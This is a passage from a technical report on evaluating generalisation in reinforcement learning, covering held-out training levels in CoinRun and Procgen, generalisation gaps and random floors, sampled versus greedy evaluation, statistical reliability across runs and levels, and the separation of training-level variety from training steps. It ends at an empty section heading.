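The results depended on the number of training seeds. Cart-pole agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, most visibly at p = 0.5 and p = 1. Agents trained on 100 seeds did not learn them and still learned to balance the pole at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, though their performance collapsed at p = 1. In Thrower, the random rewards were also easy to memorise with one seed and much harder with 100.

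A short calculation helps to explain this. The multipliers average zero, so over many seeds the average reward in any bin is

(1 − p) × R + p × 0 = (1 − p)R,

where R is the original reward. At p = 0.5, half of the original signal remains, and an agent that cannot tell the seeds apart should still learn the right behaviour. At p = 1 nothing remains.

Zhang et al. attribute the result for 100 seeds to the network's lack of capacity to memorise so many random rewards, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Cart-pole starts differ by only a few degrees, and after some steps the agent can no longer tell from the four numbers it observes which seed the episode began from. Even a very large network without memory could not identify the right multiplier. In the mazes with flipped rewards, by contrast, the agent could recognise each level from its layout, and it memorised a thousand of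 them. It could also recognise individual MNIST images, and it memorised random labels for all 10,000 training images perfectly, although the researchers had to use a larger network, ResNet-18.

The cart-pole is also a weak setting for this test. The researchers point out that any positive reward encourages the agent to make the episode last longer, which is what the original task requires, so an agent can learn from a random reward and still score well on the real one. Thrower does not have this problem, but its returns at different values of p are not directly comparable because the multipliers also change what a random policy would earn.

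### CoinRun's 16,000 levels

Six months after Zhang's paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018), from OpenAI, applied the same kind of split to CoinRun, a video game it introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, has to reach a coin that is always at the far right, and dies if it touches an obstacle. Only the coin gives reward, so mean return is proportional to the share of levels the agent completes. Each seed generates one level, including its length, obstacles and difficulty.

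The researchers trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which practically every episode used a new level. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn training sets, so that the result did not depend on one selection of levels, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They also compared the Nature-CNN network, which has three convolutional layers, with the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for most of the training sets.

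| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

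When trained on 100 levels, both networks complete almost all of them but only two thirds of new levels. The deeper network's gap between training and new levels falls to just under 2 points with 4,000 training levels, while the shallower network needs 16,000 to get that close. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the algorithm and its network as well as the game.

The gap between training and test scores also closes differently for the two networks. IMPALA-CNN's training score stays high while its test score catches up. For Nature-CNN, about a third of the narrowing between 100 and 16,000 levels comes from a fall in its training score.

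OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, estimated that agents with fixed training sets saw each level thousands to millions of times. This is too high by the summary's own figures. At about 100 steps per episode, 256 million training steps are about 2.6 million episodes, or roughly 26,000 visits to each of 100 levels but only 160 to each of 16,000. The shallower network still had a small generalisation gap after 160 visits per level.

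Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed even more training levels to generalise in other games. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only a nine-by-nine patch of a maze that can be 25 cells wide, so it has to remember where it has been. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes the figures were 99% and 87%, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to find several coins scattered around a larger level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged a return of 14.0 in training and 2.2 on the test levels.

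On CoinRun-Platforms, training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, but rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. This rise would be unusual in supervised learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The researchers suggest that a varied set includes easy levels where the agent can learn skills for the hard ones, so generalisation within the training set makes training more successful.

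"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" proposed 500 CoinRun levels as a standard training set, because ordinary agents trained on them do badly enough on new levels for improvements to show. In its experiments, penalising large network weights and covering random patches of the image with colour both raised test scores. Making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more than either.

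### The Procgen protocol

CoinRun was only one game, and its levels might have been unusual. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen, which include mazes, shooting games and platform games. All have the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64×64-pixel image. The physics is deterministic, so the seed determines the entire level and how it responds to the agent.

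The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Running that experiment for every new algorithm would be too expensive, so they recommended a single point on the curve:

| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
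| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
| Approximate GPU time per game | 24 hours | 3 hours |

Easy mode, meant for people with less computing power, uses the familiar 200 levels. Hard mode uses 500 because generalisation starts to appear at around that number. With far fewer levels almost every algorithm would fail, and with far more the generalisation gap would be too small to separate good methods from bad ones.

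To combine games with different scoring systems, they use a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R is the agent's mean return, R_min is the return of a policy without access to the screen, and R_max is the highest possible return or an estimate of it. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so a mean return of 8 is normalised to (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. The benchmark score is the average normalised return over all 16 games.

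Another experiment showed that the older way of testing could miss a failure to generalise. In training, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game, always starting from the same level and moving on only when they completed it. In most games they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to make steady progress. A test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

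The protocol is still in use, with small variations. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on an endless supply from level 200 onwards. Cobbe's full distribution includes the training levels, but 200 levels among billions make no noticeable difference. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trains on 200 levels and tests on a fixed set of 100 starting at level 1,000. He argues that researchers should also report a random floor and how the agent chooses its actions in the test. A fixed set makes comparisons fairer because every agent faces the same levels, but 100 levels represent the full distribution less precisely than an endless supply.

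### One level, a small set or nearly all of them

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols for environments where researchers control only the seeds: training on a single context, on a small set of contexts, or on all contexts except a few held out for testing.

Training on a single context shows how badly an agent can overfit. The test is very demanding because the agent cannot learn from one level which features will change in the next. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, agents trained on one human-designed level of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* scored 7.0 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the four other human-designed levels. Agents trained on four of the five levels scored 1.9 out of 8 on the fifth, which is better but still poor.

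Kirk and his co-authors knew of no examples of this protocol in purely procedural environments, but Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) have since provided one in *Leveraging weights signals*. They trained each agent on a single layout of a small grid world and tested it on 1,000 others. They wanted to predict from an agent's network weights how well it would generalise, so they needed agents of very different quality, including some that failed completely. Training on many layouts would have made the agents too similar. Because the grid world has few distinct layouts, they added random noise to the observations so that no test observation had appeared in training. A test layout could therefore be the training layout with added noise, which means the score partly measures resistance to noise. In their other environment, CoinRun, they trained each agent on 20 levels and tested it on 500 unseen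 ones.

Studies of generalisation usually train agents on a small set of contexts, as both Procgen settings do. The set is small enough for an agent to memorise but varied enough for it to learn something general, so the test can distinguish algorithms that memorise more from those that generalise more. The result applies only to the chosen number of levels. In CoinRun, the deeper and shallower networks perform equally well with 100 training levels, but they are 10 points apart with 500 and 17 points apart with 4,000, so testing only with 100 levels would have missed the difference.

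The same approach works when the context is a set of physical parameters. Benad and colleagues run the trained agent ten times in each context and report a separate average for each set of contexts, so readers can see the scores and calculate the gap themselves.

Training on nearly all contexts reveals much less about generalisation. The agent rarely sees the same level twice, so it has little chance to memorise levels, and its training return is already close to a test score. In the unlimited version of CoinRun, training and test scores differ by less than a point for both networks. Such an experiment mainly measures how well the algorithm learns from varied experience. Cobbe and colleagues accept learning speed in this setting as a reasonable proxy for generalisation, but they warn that the two don't always improve together. For instance, well-chosen training settings may speed up learning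 without improving performance on unseen levels after training on a fixed set.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless think that holding out some contexts in this way should be standard in all reinforcement learning research, even research that isn't about generalisation. It takes almost no extra effort, and it rules out the worst case, in which an agent scores highly by memorising the levels it is tested on.

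## What can a generalisation gap hide?

A policy that chooses its actions at random has a generalisation gap of about zero because it plays equally badly on training levels and new ones, so it would appear to generalise perfectly if the gap were the only measure. The gap measures only the difference between the two returns, not how high either one is. An agent that completes 95% of its training levels and 90% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points, and so does an agent that completes 10% and 5%.

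The gap can also shrink without any benefit on new levels if a method lowers training return and leaves test return unchanged. This accounts for part of the narrowing for CoinRun's shallower network.

### The case for the gap

Kirk and colleagues argue that the gap is still useful in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, they say, the test cases are usually close to those a program will handle in use, so the test score is the measure that matters. Reinforcement learning benchmarks are often very unlike the real tasks, and performance varies greatly with the task and with settings such as the learning rate. A high test score on a video game is therefore weak evidence about performance on anything else, and the drop from training to test may be more informative.

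Suppose algorithm A scores 9 in training and 6 on the test, while algorithm B scores 5.5 and 5. A is better on the test, but its gap is 3 and B's is 0.5. Someone deploying one of them in a new setting might prefer B, because its performance there is less likely to fall far below its training score. A small gap can also draw attention to a method that narrows the gap only by lowering training performance. Researchers could combine that method with one that raises training performance, and test performance should rise if the two don't interfere.

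The preference for B assumes that an algorithm with a large gap on one benchmark will also lose a lot of performance elsewhere, an assumption Kirk and his co-authors do not test. If the new setting resembles the test levels, A is better. Even if it doesn't, A's score has to fall a full point more than B's before the two are equal. The argument for B is strongest where an unexpected failure does much more harm than a mediocre average.

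Besides the random policy's gap of zero, they point out that the size of a gap means little if the rewards in training and testing are not comparable, and they doubt that research guided by the gap alone would make robust progress. They recommend first reporting test performance on benchmarks built around a specific difficulty, such as visual distractions or sparse rewards. They would then use the gap to separate algorithms with similar test scores, or to inform users who need assurance more than a high average.

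This advice deals with the random policy only if readers can recognise a low test score. In the Procgen game heist, where the reward is 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise, a mean return of 2.88 is slightly below that of random play, although it looks like a modest success.

### A floor under both returns

Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games to show why a gap needs a random floor, which is the return of random play on the same levels. The agents trained for 8 million steps each on 200 levels, with another 100 held out. Each game had six training runs, three with the standard IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. Keshari tested every final policy on three random draws of levels from each set, with 128 episodes per draw, so each return averages 384 episodes. A uniformly random policy then played the same draws under the same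 procedure, which took only minutes.

Procgen's normalised return also has a lower reference point, R_min, but each game has one published R_min that is used for both training and test returns, so it cancels out when we subtract them. Keshari's floor has a separate value for each level set.

He also tested every policy with both sampled and greedy evaluation. A PPO policy gives a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. Sampled evaluation draws an action from those probabilities, as the agent does in training, while greedy evaluation always takes the most probable action. The table shows mean held-out returns and gaps over the six runs.

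| Game | Floor, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Sampled gap | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
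| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

Under sampled evaluation, the generalisation gap is almost the same in miner (1.55) and heist (1.54). In miner, the agents scored 7.48 on training levels, where random play scored 1.24, and 5.93 on held-out levels, where random play scored 1.17. Their advantage over random play was therefore 6.24 on training levels and 4.76 on held-out levels, so about three quarters of it carried over.

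In heist, the agents earned 4.42 on training levels, where random play earned 3.54. On held-out levels they earned 2.88 and random play earned 3.15, which means the agents completed about 29% of the levels and random play about 32%. The generalisation gap of 1.54 is well established (95% interval 1.26 to 1.82), but the agents' play on new levels was indistinguishable from chance.

A random policy's measured gap is only roughly zero. On heist, it was 3.54 − 3.15 = 0.39. Each of these two floors has a standard error of 0.24, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.34, and 0.39 could easily be chance. Subtracting the corresponding floor from each return before comparing them reduces the heist gap from 1.54 to 1.15.

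The sampled policies scored clearly above the floor on held-out levels in five games. The results for bigfish and bossfight were inconclusive because the two networks performed very differently and there were only six runs.

### One network, two policies

When evaluated greedily in miner, the same trained networks earned 0.60 on held-out levels, about a tenth of their sampled return and below the floor in all six runs. The greedy gap is only 0.61, so a reader who saw only the gaps would conclude that the agents generalise better when they act greedily.

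No simple correction converts between sampled and greedy scores, because which one is higher depends on the game. Sampling scored higher in miner, coinrun and heist, but greedy play scored higher in all six fruitbot runs and in five of the six bossfight runs. In starpilot, where the policies were closest to deterministic, the two scores were too close to tell apart.

A policy's preferred actions can be worse than random ones. Keshari suggests that a policy with no strong preference still picks its top-ranked action, and may repeat a failing sequence that random play would eventually break. Procgen's physics is deterministic, so if a greedy agent without memory walks into a wall and sees the same image again, it will walk into the wall again.

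Another possible explanation is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In miner, three actions all move the character left. If a policy gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and another action 0.25, it moves left 60% of the time when it samples actions, but never when it always takes the most probable one. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions and choosing the most probable group. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps in miner and 73% in heist, but held-out returns stayed below the floor in both. The repeated failures are therefore a more likely cause, though he did not isolate their effect. He identified equivalent actions using states visited in random play, and some may not be equivalent in the states a trained agent visits.

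The duplicate actions also make a policy's entropy an unreliable shortcut for measuring a floor. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. It is zero if one action has all the probability and ln 15, or about 2.71, if all 15 are equally likely, so a high value might suggest that the agent has learned little. Using entropy cut-offs he chose himself, Keshari flagged six of the eight games, including miner and fruitbot, even though their sampled policies were far above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy in each game came from probability spread across actions with identical effects.

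He then read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to check which rule other researchers use. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-like agents. Only two set the rule deliberately, while three inherit it from a default setting in the code and six reuse the sampling step of the training loop. Those six also report a running average over recent test episodes while training continues, so the score mixes results from several versions of the policy.

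Each project measures its training and test returns the same way, so the audit found no mismatched gaps. Keshari examined code rather than published results and does not claim that any published number is wrong. Sampling is also a reasonable choice, since it tests the policy that the algorithm trained. But if nobody deliberately chose to sample, the paper is unlikely to mention it, and a later study that uses greedy evaluation could get very different numbers from the same network.

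The agents were weak, which limits how far the results apply. Their mean normalised return on held-out levels was 0.19, partly because training was short. Well-trained policies tend to favour one action more strongly, so the two rules should usually differ less. The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, all in easy mode. Random play is also a very weak baseline. Dodgeball's sampled policies clearly beat it, but their normalised return was −0.02, slightly below that of a policy that cannot see the screen.

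### Chance in the choice of levels

Procgen picks different test levels each time unless the researcher sets a seed, and this can change a conclusion. Keshari compared his two networks on heist after longer training, testing the same trained agents on three draws of levels. The p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so whether this difference counted as significant depended on the draw.

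The two networks' generalisation gaps differed significantly on every draw, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because, under sampled evaluation, both networks' held-out returns were close to the floor, and about a third of the difference in gaps came from their returns on the training levels.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the effect of the test levels from other sources of chance. He trained 30 pairs of agents to fetch a ball in small grid worlds that they could see only in part. One agent in each pair had a memory and the other did not. He tested all 60 on the same 64 new maps, then repeated the test three times without changing the agents. For one type of agent, the variance of the mean test score is

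σ²_run/S + σ²_run×map/(S·M) + σ²_noise/(S·M·R) + σ²_map/M.

- S is the number of training runs, M the number of maps and R the number of times each agent plays each map.
- σ²_run is the variance between training runs.
- σ²_run×map reflects that different runs find different maps hard.
- σ²_noise is the variance between repeated attempts by the same agent at the same map.
- σ²_map reflects that some maps are harder for every agent.

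More training runs shrink the first three terms but not the last. The last term cancels out when we compare two agents on the same maps and make a claim about only those maps. It matters for a generalisation gap because that is a claim about new levels in general.

For the agents without memory, σ²_map was 0.0911. With 64 maps, the last term alone gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 × √(0.0911/64), or about ±7 percentage points, even with unlimited training runs. Narrowing that to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps. The variances are specific to this task, but the formula applies to any test on a random sample of levels, including Procgen's.

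Converting scores to pass or fail makes the noise worse. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning it scored at least 75% on two tests in a row. Repeating the tests changed this result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two types of agent would take 11 pairs of runs using success rates, but 93 using pass-or-fail results.

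### Chance in the training runs

Training the same algorithm again, with new initial weights and new random actions, gives a different agent. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that most studies trained between three and ten agents per game and often reported only an average. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly picked a few of those runs and recalculated the median score. The medians varied so much that the published ranking of two of the algorithms may have been wrong.

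They recommend reporting an interval, which researchers can calculate by bootstrapping:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing runs separately for each game keeps the games equally represented. In tests, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

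For the overall score, they prefer the interquartile mean. Ten runs on each of 16 games give 160 scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 40 and the highest 40, then averages the other 80. One extremely high score therefore can't dominate it, as it can an ordinary mean, and its intervals are much narrower than the median's.

Agarwal and colleagues applied these ideas to published Procgen methods, using ten runs per game. For each claimed improvement, they estimated the probability that the new method beats the older one on a randomly chosen game. Several estimates were between 50% and 70%, where 50% means neither method is more likely to win. For UCB-DrAC, which its designers had presented as better than PLR, the estimate was only 40–50%.

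Later work shows that ten runs can still be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. The probability that none of ten runs fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When none fail, the average is too high and a bootstrap interval is too narrow, because resampling cannot produce a failure that is not in the data. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

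In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two of the eight tasks was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three had happened to agree. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, checked bootstrap intervals against hundreds of thousands of runs of eight simple algorithms. The intervals became reliable between 10 and 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments, and they recommend at least 100. Few researchers can do that many when one Procgen run takes hours. *Position* concludes that benchmark rankings should not be the only evidence for an algorithm.

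The interquartile mean can also hide rare failures, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. If an algorithm fails completely in one of ten runs on each of 16 games, all 16 failures can be among the 40 lowest of the 160 scores and be discarded. Patterson and colleagues therefore think the interquartile mean is most useful for combining games of very different difficulty, and warn against using it to remove a single algorithm's bad runs. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean because it includes those runs. The ordinary mean seems safer for measuring generalisation, since the test should reveal when an occasional agent fails on new levels.

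Patterson and his co-authors also recommend comparing algorithms in pairs that share the same random seeds and calculating the interval for the difference, because some of the chance variation then cancels out. The same reasoning applies to a generalisation gap. Keshari subtracts each agent's test return from its own training return, then calculates an interval from the six gaps. He warns that the interval may be too narrow with so few runs.

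Researchers disagree about significance tests. Agarwal and his co-authors advise against them because they reduce a result to significant or not, and because a trivial difference becomes significant with enough data. Keshari uses them alongside intervals and corrects for testing eight games at once. Without a correction, eight independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Under sampled evaluation, his test left bigfish and bossfight undecided, while a less strict, simpler rule would have put them above the floor. He committed to the stricter test in a written plan, but only after seeing a first round of results, so he does not call it preregistration.

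### What to report with a gap

A reader can interpret a gap if the researcher also reports five things:

- Which saved version of the policy (the checkpoint) produced both returns. Some Atari studies reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this difference could be larger than the difference between the algorithms.
- Whether the agent sampled its actions or acted greedily, with the same rule for both sets of levels.
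- The seeds that fix which levels the test uses and any random actions, so that others can repeat it exactly. Several draws are better than one, but they are not extra training runs, because the same agents play all of them.
- The random floor on the training levels and on the held-out levels, under the same procedure.
- The statistical tests or intervals, chosen before the analysis, with the number of training runs.

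On miner, the final policies after 8 million steps earned 7.48 on training levels (floor 1.24) and 5.93 on held-out levels (floor 1.17). The evaluation used sampled actions and three seeded draws of 128 episodes per level set. The mean gap over six runs was 1.55, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 1.05 to 1.97.

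## Why measure generalisation separately from sample complexity?

An agent can fail on new levels because it trained on too few levels or because it did not train for long enough. More training on the same levels helps in the second case but may do nothing in the first, so researchers need to know which problem they have.

### Two budgets

Let N be the number of distinct training contexts and T the total number of environment steps in training. (In the formula for the generalisation gap, T was the length of one episode.) Sample complexity concerns T. Kirk and colleagues define context-efficiency as the analogous concept for N. A test of context-efficiency limits the number of training contexts, from one to the whole set, rather than the number of steps.

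Kirk and his co-authors define the zero-shot problem so that both the training contexts and the amount of training can be limited. The researcher chooses the contexts, and the algorithm has to produce a policy within N_s steps and N_e episodes. Procgen's easy mode has 200 training levels, with N_s set to 25 million and N_e infinite. Each level therefore gets 125,000 steps on average, which is more than a thousand attempts if an episode lasts about 100 steps. Kirk and his co-authors expect extra steps to make a test easier only up to a point, because extra steps rarely add variety, whereas even a little extra variety can improve performance.

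In offline learning, the size of the dataset tends to limit both the amount of experience and its variety. A log of 1,000 episodes holds at most 1,000 starting situations, and a researcher who discards half of the log loses some of both. The earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite used such datasets. In 2005, Murphy defined generalisation error as the average difference in value between the optimal policy and the policy an algorithm learned from a fixed batch of data. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires knowing the optimal policy, which is infeasible in many environments. In 2017, François-Lavet and colleagues studied overfitting in problems where the agent cannot observe the full state. They used only fixed batches so that they could control the number of samples.

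An online agent can collect many steps from a single seed, so limiting steps does not control how varied its experience is. Zhang and her co-authors limited the seeds instead. On Reacher and Thrower, every agent trained for 10 million steps, whether it had one seed or 100. (Their appendix gives 100 million for Thrower.) The agent with one seed spent all 10 million steps on the same starting situation, while the agent with 100 seeds spent about 100,000 on each. If the second agent does better on new seeds, more experience cannot be the reason.

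Zhang and her co-authors say that their method "decouples evaluation of generalization from sample complexity for online methods". The separation is a little less clean on the smaller control tasks, because they fixed the number of episodes rather than the number of steps. A cart-pole episode lasts longer when the agent balances well, so a good agent gets more steps out of 10,000 episodes than a bad one. On Acrobot a good agent gets fewer steps, since success ends the episode. This is a good reason to state both N_s and N_e.

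Whether the amount of experience or the number of training environments deserves more attention depends on which is harder to increase. Procgen can generate new levels with almost no effort, so the limit of 200 training levels exists only to test generalisation. For a household robot, a thousand more hours in the same kitchen may be much easier to arrange than access to a hundred more kitchens.

### When the fast learner loses

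In this invented example, two algorithms train on the same 200 levels of a game, and we test both on new levels during training. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training steps | Fast learner, training | Fast learner, new levels | Slow learner, training | Slow learner, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 80 | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 10 million | 96 | 55 | 75 | 64 |
| 40 million | 96 | 55 | 92 | 76 |
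| 80 million | 96 | 55 | 92 | 76 |

A study that stops at 2 million steps will find that the fast learner scores 14 points higher than the slow learner on new levels. Once both have plateaued, the fast learner scores 21 points lower. Both results are correct, but the first mostly reflects learning speed. The generalisation gap at 2 million steps is smaller for the slow learner (4 points against 30), largely because it has not yet learned much that could fail to transfer.

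Sample complexity depends on the target completion rate. The fast learner needs 2 million steps to complete half of the new levels, and the slow learner needs more. The slow learner reaches 75% within 40 million steps, but the fast learner never does, however long it trains on these 200 levels.

Now suppose we train the fast learner again on 2,000 levels, still for 40 million steps, and it completes 85% of new levels. Its problem was too few training levels, and extending the first experiment would not have revealed this.

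### More steps on the same 200 levels

Keshari trained agents on three Procgen games for 8 million and 25 million steps, with the same 200 training levels. The table shows mean returns when the agents sample their actions.

| Game | Steps | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| fruitbot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
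| fruitbot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| starpilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| starpilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |

Heist is the clearest case of poor generalisation that more training steps did not fix. The agents went from completing 44% of their training levels to 69%, but only from 29% to 30% of held-out levels, no better than random play. The 95% interval for the difference between the longer-trained agents and random play runs from −0.73 to 0.44, so at best they completed about four more levels in a hundred than random play did. Keshari notes that the original Procgen paper's curve for heist ends near 2 on held-out levels, so the failure is not specific to his setup.

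In fruitbot, the held-out return fell by about two points while the training return rose by nearly three. A researcher who watched only the training return would have thought the longer runs were an improvement.

Starpilot complicates the argument because its gap changed during training while the algorithm and the 200 levels stayed the same. At 8 million steps the gap was indistinguishable from zero (interval −0.79 to 0.48), and at 25 million it was clearly positive (1.39 to 2.77). The gap therefore depends partly on how long the agents have trained. The agents also became much better at new levels as the gap grew, with held-out return rising by 9.5 points, about 80% of the rise in training return.

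The two budgets are therefore only partly separate. Limiting the seeds lets a researcher change N without changing T, but the resulting gap still depends on T, because a gap can open only once the agent has learned something. It need not open steadily, as the rise and fall of test return in ThrowerMulti showed. A report of a gap needs to state both numbers, for example that the algorithm was trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps.

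Even these comparisons do not isolate T, because the number of parallel copies of the game also changed. The 8-million-step runs used 16 copies, and the longer runs used 256. Each copy contributed 256 steps before every update, so the shorter runs updated the policy 1,953 times on batches of 4,096 steps, while the longer runs updated it only about 381 times on batches of 65,536. Keshari therefore calls this a comparison of two configurations rather than two training lengths. The heist result still shows that training return can rise substantially without any measurable gain on new levels, but it does not show how much of the change was due to the extra steps.

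### Variety and volume in offline data

Researchers can also separate the budgets offline if they control how the dataset is collected. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) did this for Procgen in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They first held the dataset at one million transitions (records of single environment steps) and increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000. Training performance barely changed, while performance on new levels rose. They then held the number of levels at 200 and increased the dataset from one million transitions to five million and then ten million. Training and test performance both rose only slightly, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

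So ten times as much data from the same levels helped these algorithms less than keeping the amount of data fixed and drawing it from more levels. However, the data came from PPO agents that had themselves trained for 25 million steps on the corresponding number of levels. An agent trained on 100,000 levels may play in a more general way than one trained on 200, and an algorithm that learns from that agent's data could benefit from this as well as from the variety of levels.

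The other complication is that a dataset of one million transitions has room for only about 10,000 complete episodes if each lasts about 100 steps, as in CoinRun. Most of the 100,000 levels therefore can't have appeared in the data, so with that many levels, the size of the dataset does limit its variety.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same with teams of agents. In one of their environments, a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and deliver shelf items, each task is a specific layout and number of robots. They chose test tasks that differed meaningfully from the training tasks, so this is an out-of-task test in this report's terms. Adding transitions from the same warehouse tasks improved training return, but test return levelled off. Adding tasks, up to eight,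 raised test return almost steadily even though training return declined.

Adding tasks increased the amount of data as well as its variety. But in the first experiment, more data alone did little for test return, so variety is the likelier cause of the improvement. Averaged over three algorithms, test performance was 5.4 times as high with the best number of warehouse tasks as with one. In a foraging game it was only 1.3 times as high, so the value of variety differs a good deal between environments.

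More varied data does not always help. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added data from tasks with other objectives to datasets on which three offline algorithms had worked well. All three got worse, by more than 50% on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body. TD3, an algorithm without the usual safeguards against unfamiliar actions, improved with the same additions. These tests were on the original task, so they do not contradict the results on held-out levels. They do show that "more diverse data" is too vague as advice, because adding levels that share a goal can have the opposite effect to adding data that serve different goals.

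Offline learning also has a budget for the amount of training on a fixed dataset. Mediratta et al. tested three algorithms on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a written description. They trained for longer on the same human demonstrations, so the numbers of contexts and transitions did not change. Performance on the training instructions improved greatly, but performance on new instructions began to fall.

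### Curves and stopping rules

The most informative remedy is to report results for several values of both N and T. The curve over T takes almost no extra compute, because the researcher only has to test the policy at intervals during a run. The curve over N takes much more, because the researcher has to train new agents for each value of N. Five runs at each of five values of N take about 75 GPU hours for one Procgen game in easy mode and about 1,200 for all 16.

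Holding T fixed along the curve gives each level less practice as N grows. Going from 200 levels to 2,000 with the same 25 million steps cuts the practice on each level from 125,000 steps to 12,500. If training return falls as N grows, the agent may not have had enough time to learn, and a longer run at the larger N would show whether that is the cause.

When a full grid takes too much compute, researchers can fix a rule for when to stop training. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a fixed budget. It trains for 25 million steps on Procgen and reports performance over the last 100,000. This rule is simple and prevents researchers from picking the stopping point with the best results, but it favours fast learners if the budget is too small for slower ones.

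A plateau rule avoids that bias. For example, training could end when the mean training return over the last 5 million steps is less than 1% above that of the previous 5 million, with an upper limit of 100 million steps. The same rule should apply to every algorithm, and it should use training return, because using test return to decide when to stop would let the test levels influence training. Any such rule can still stop too early, since some agents stall for a long time and then improve, and test return can keep changing after training return has settled. Publishing the curve over T alongside the final number lets readers check whether returns were still changing when training stopped.

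Comparing algorithms at similar training performance also helps. In the invented example, the fast learner completes 50% of new levels when it completes 80% of its training levels, while the slow learner completes 64% of new levels when it completes 75% of its training levels. By 10 million steps, this comparison shows the eventual ranking, well before the slow learner plateaus.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

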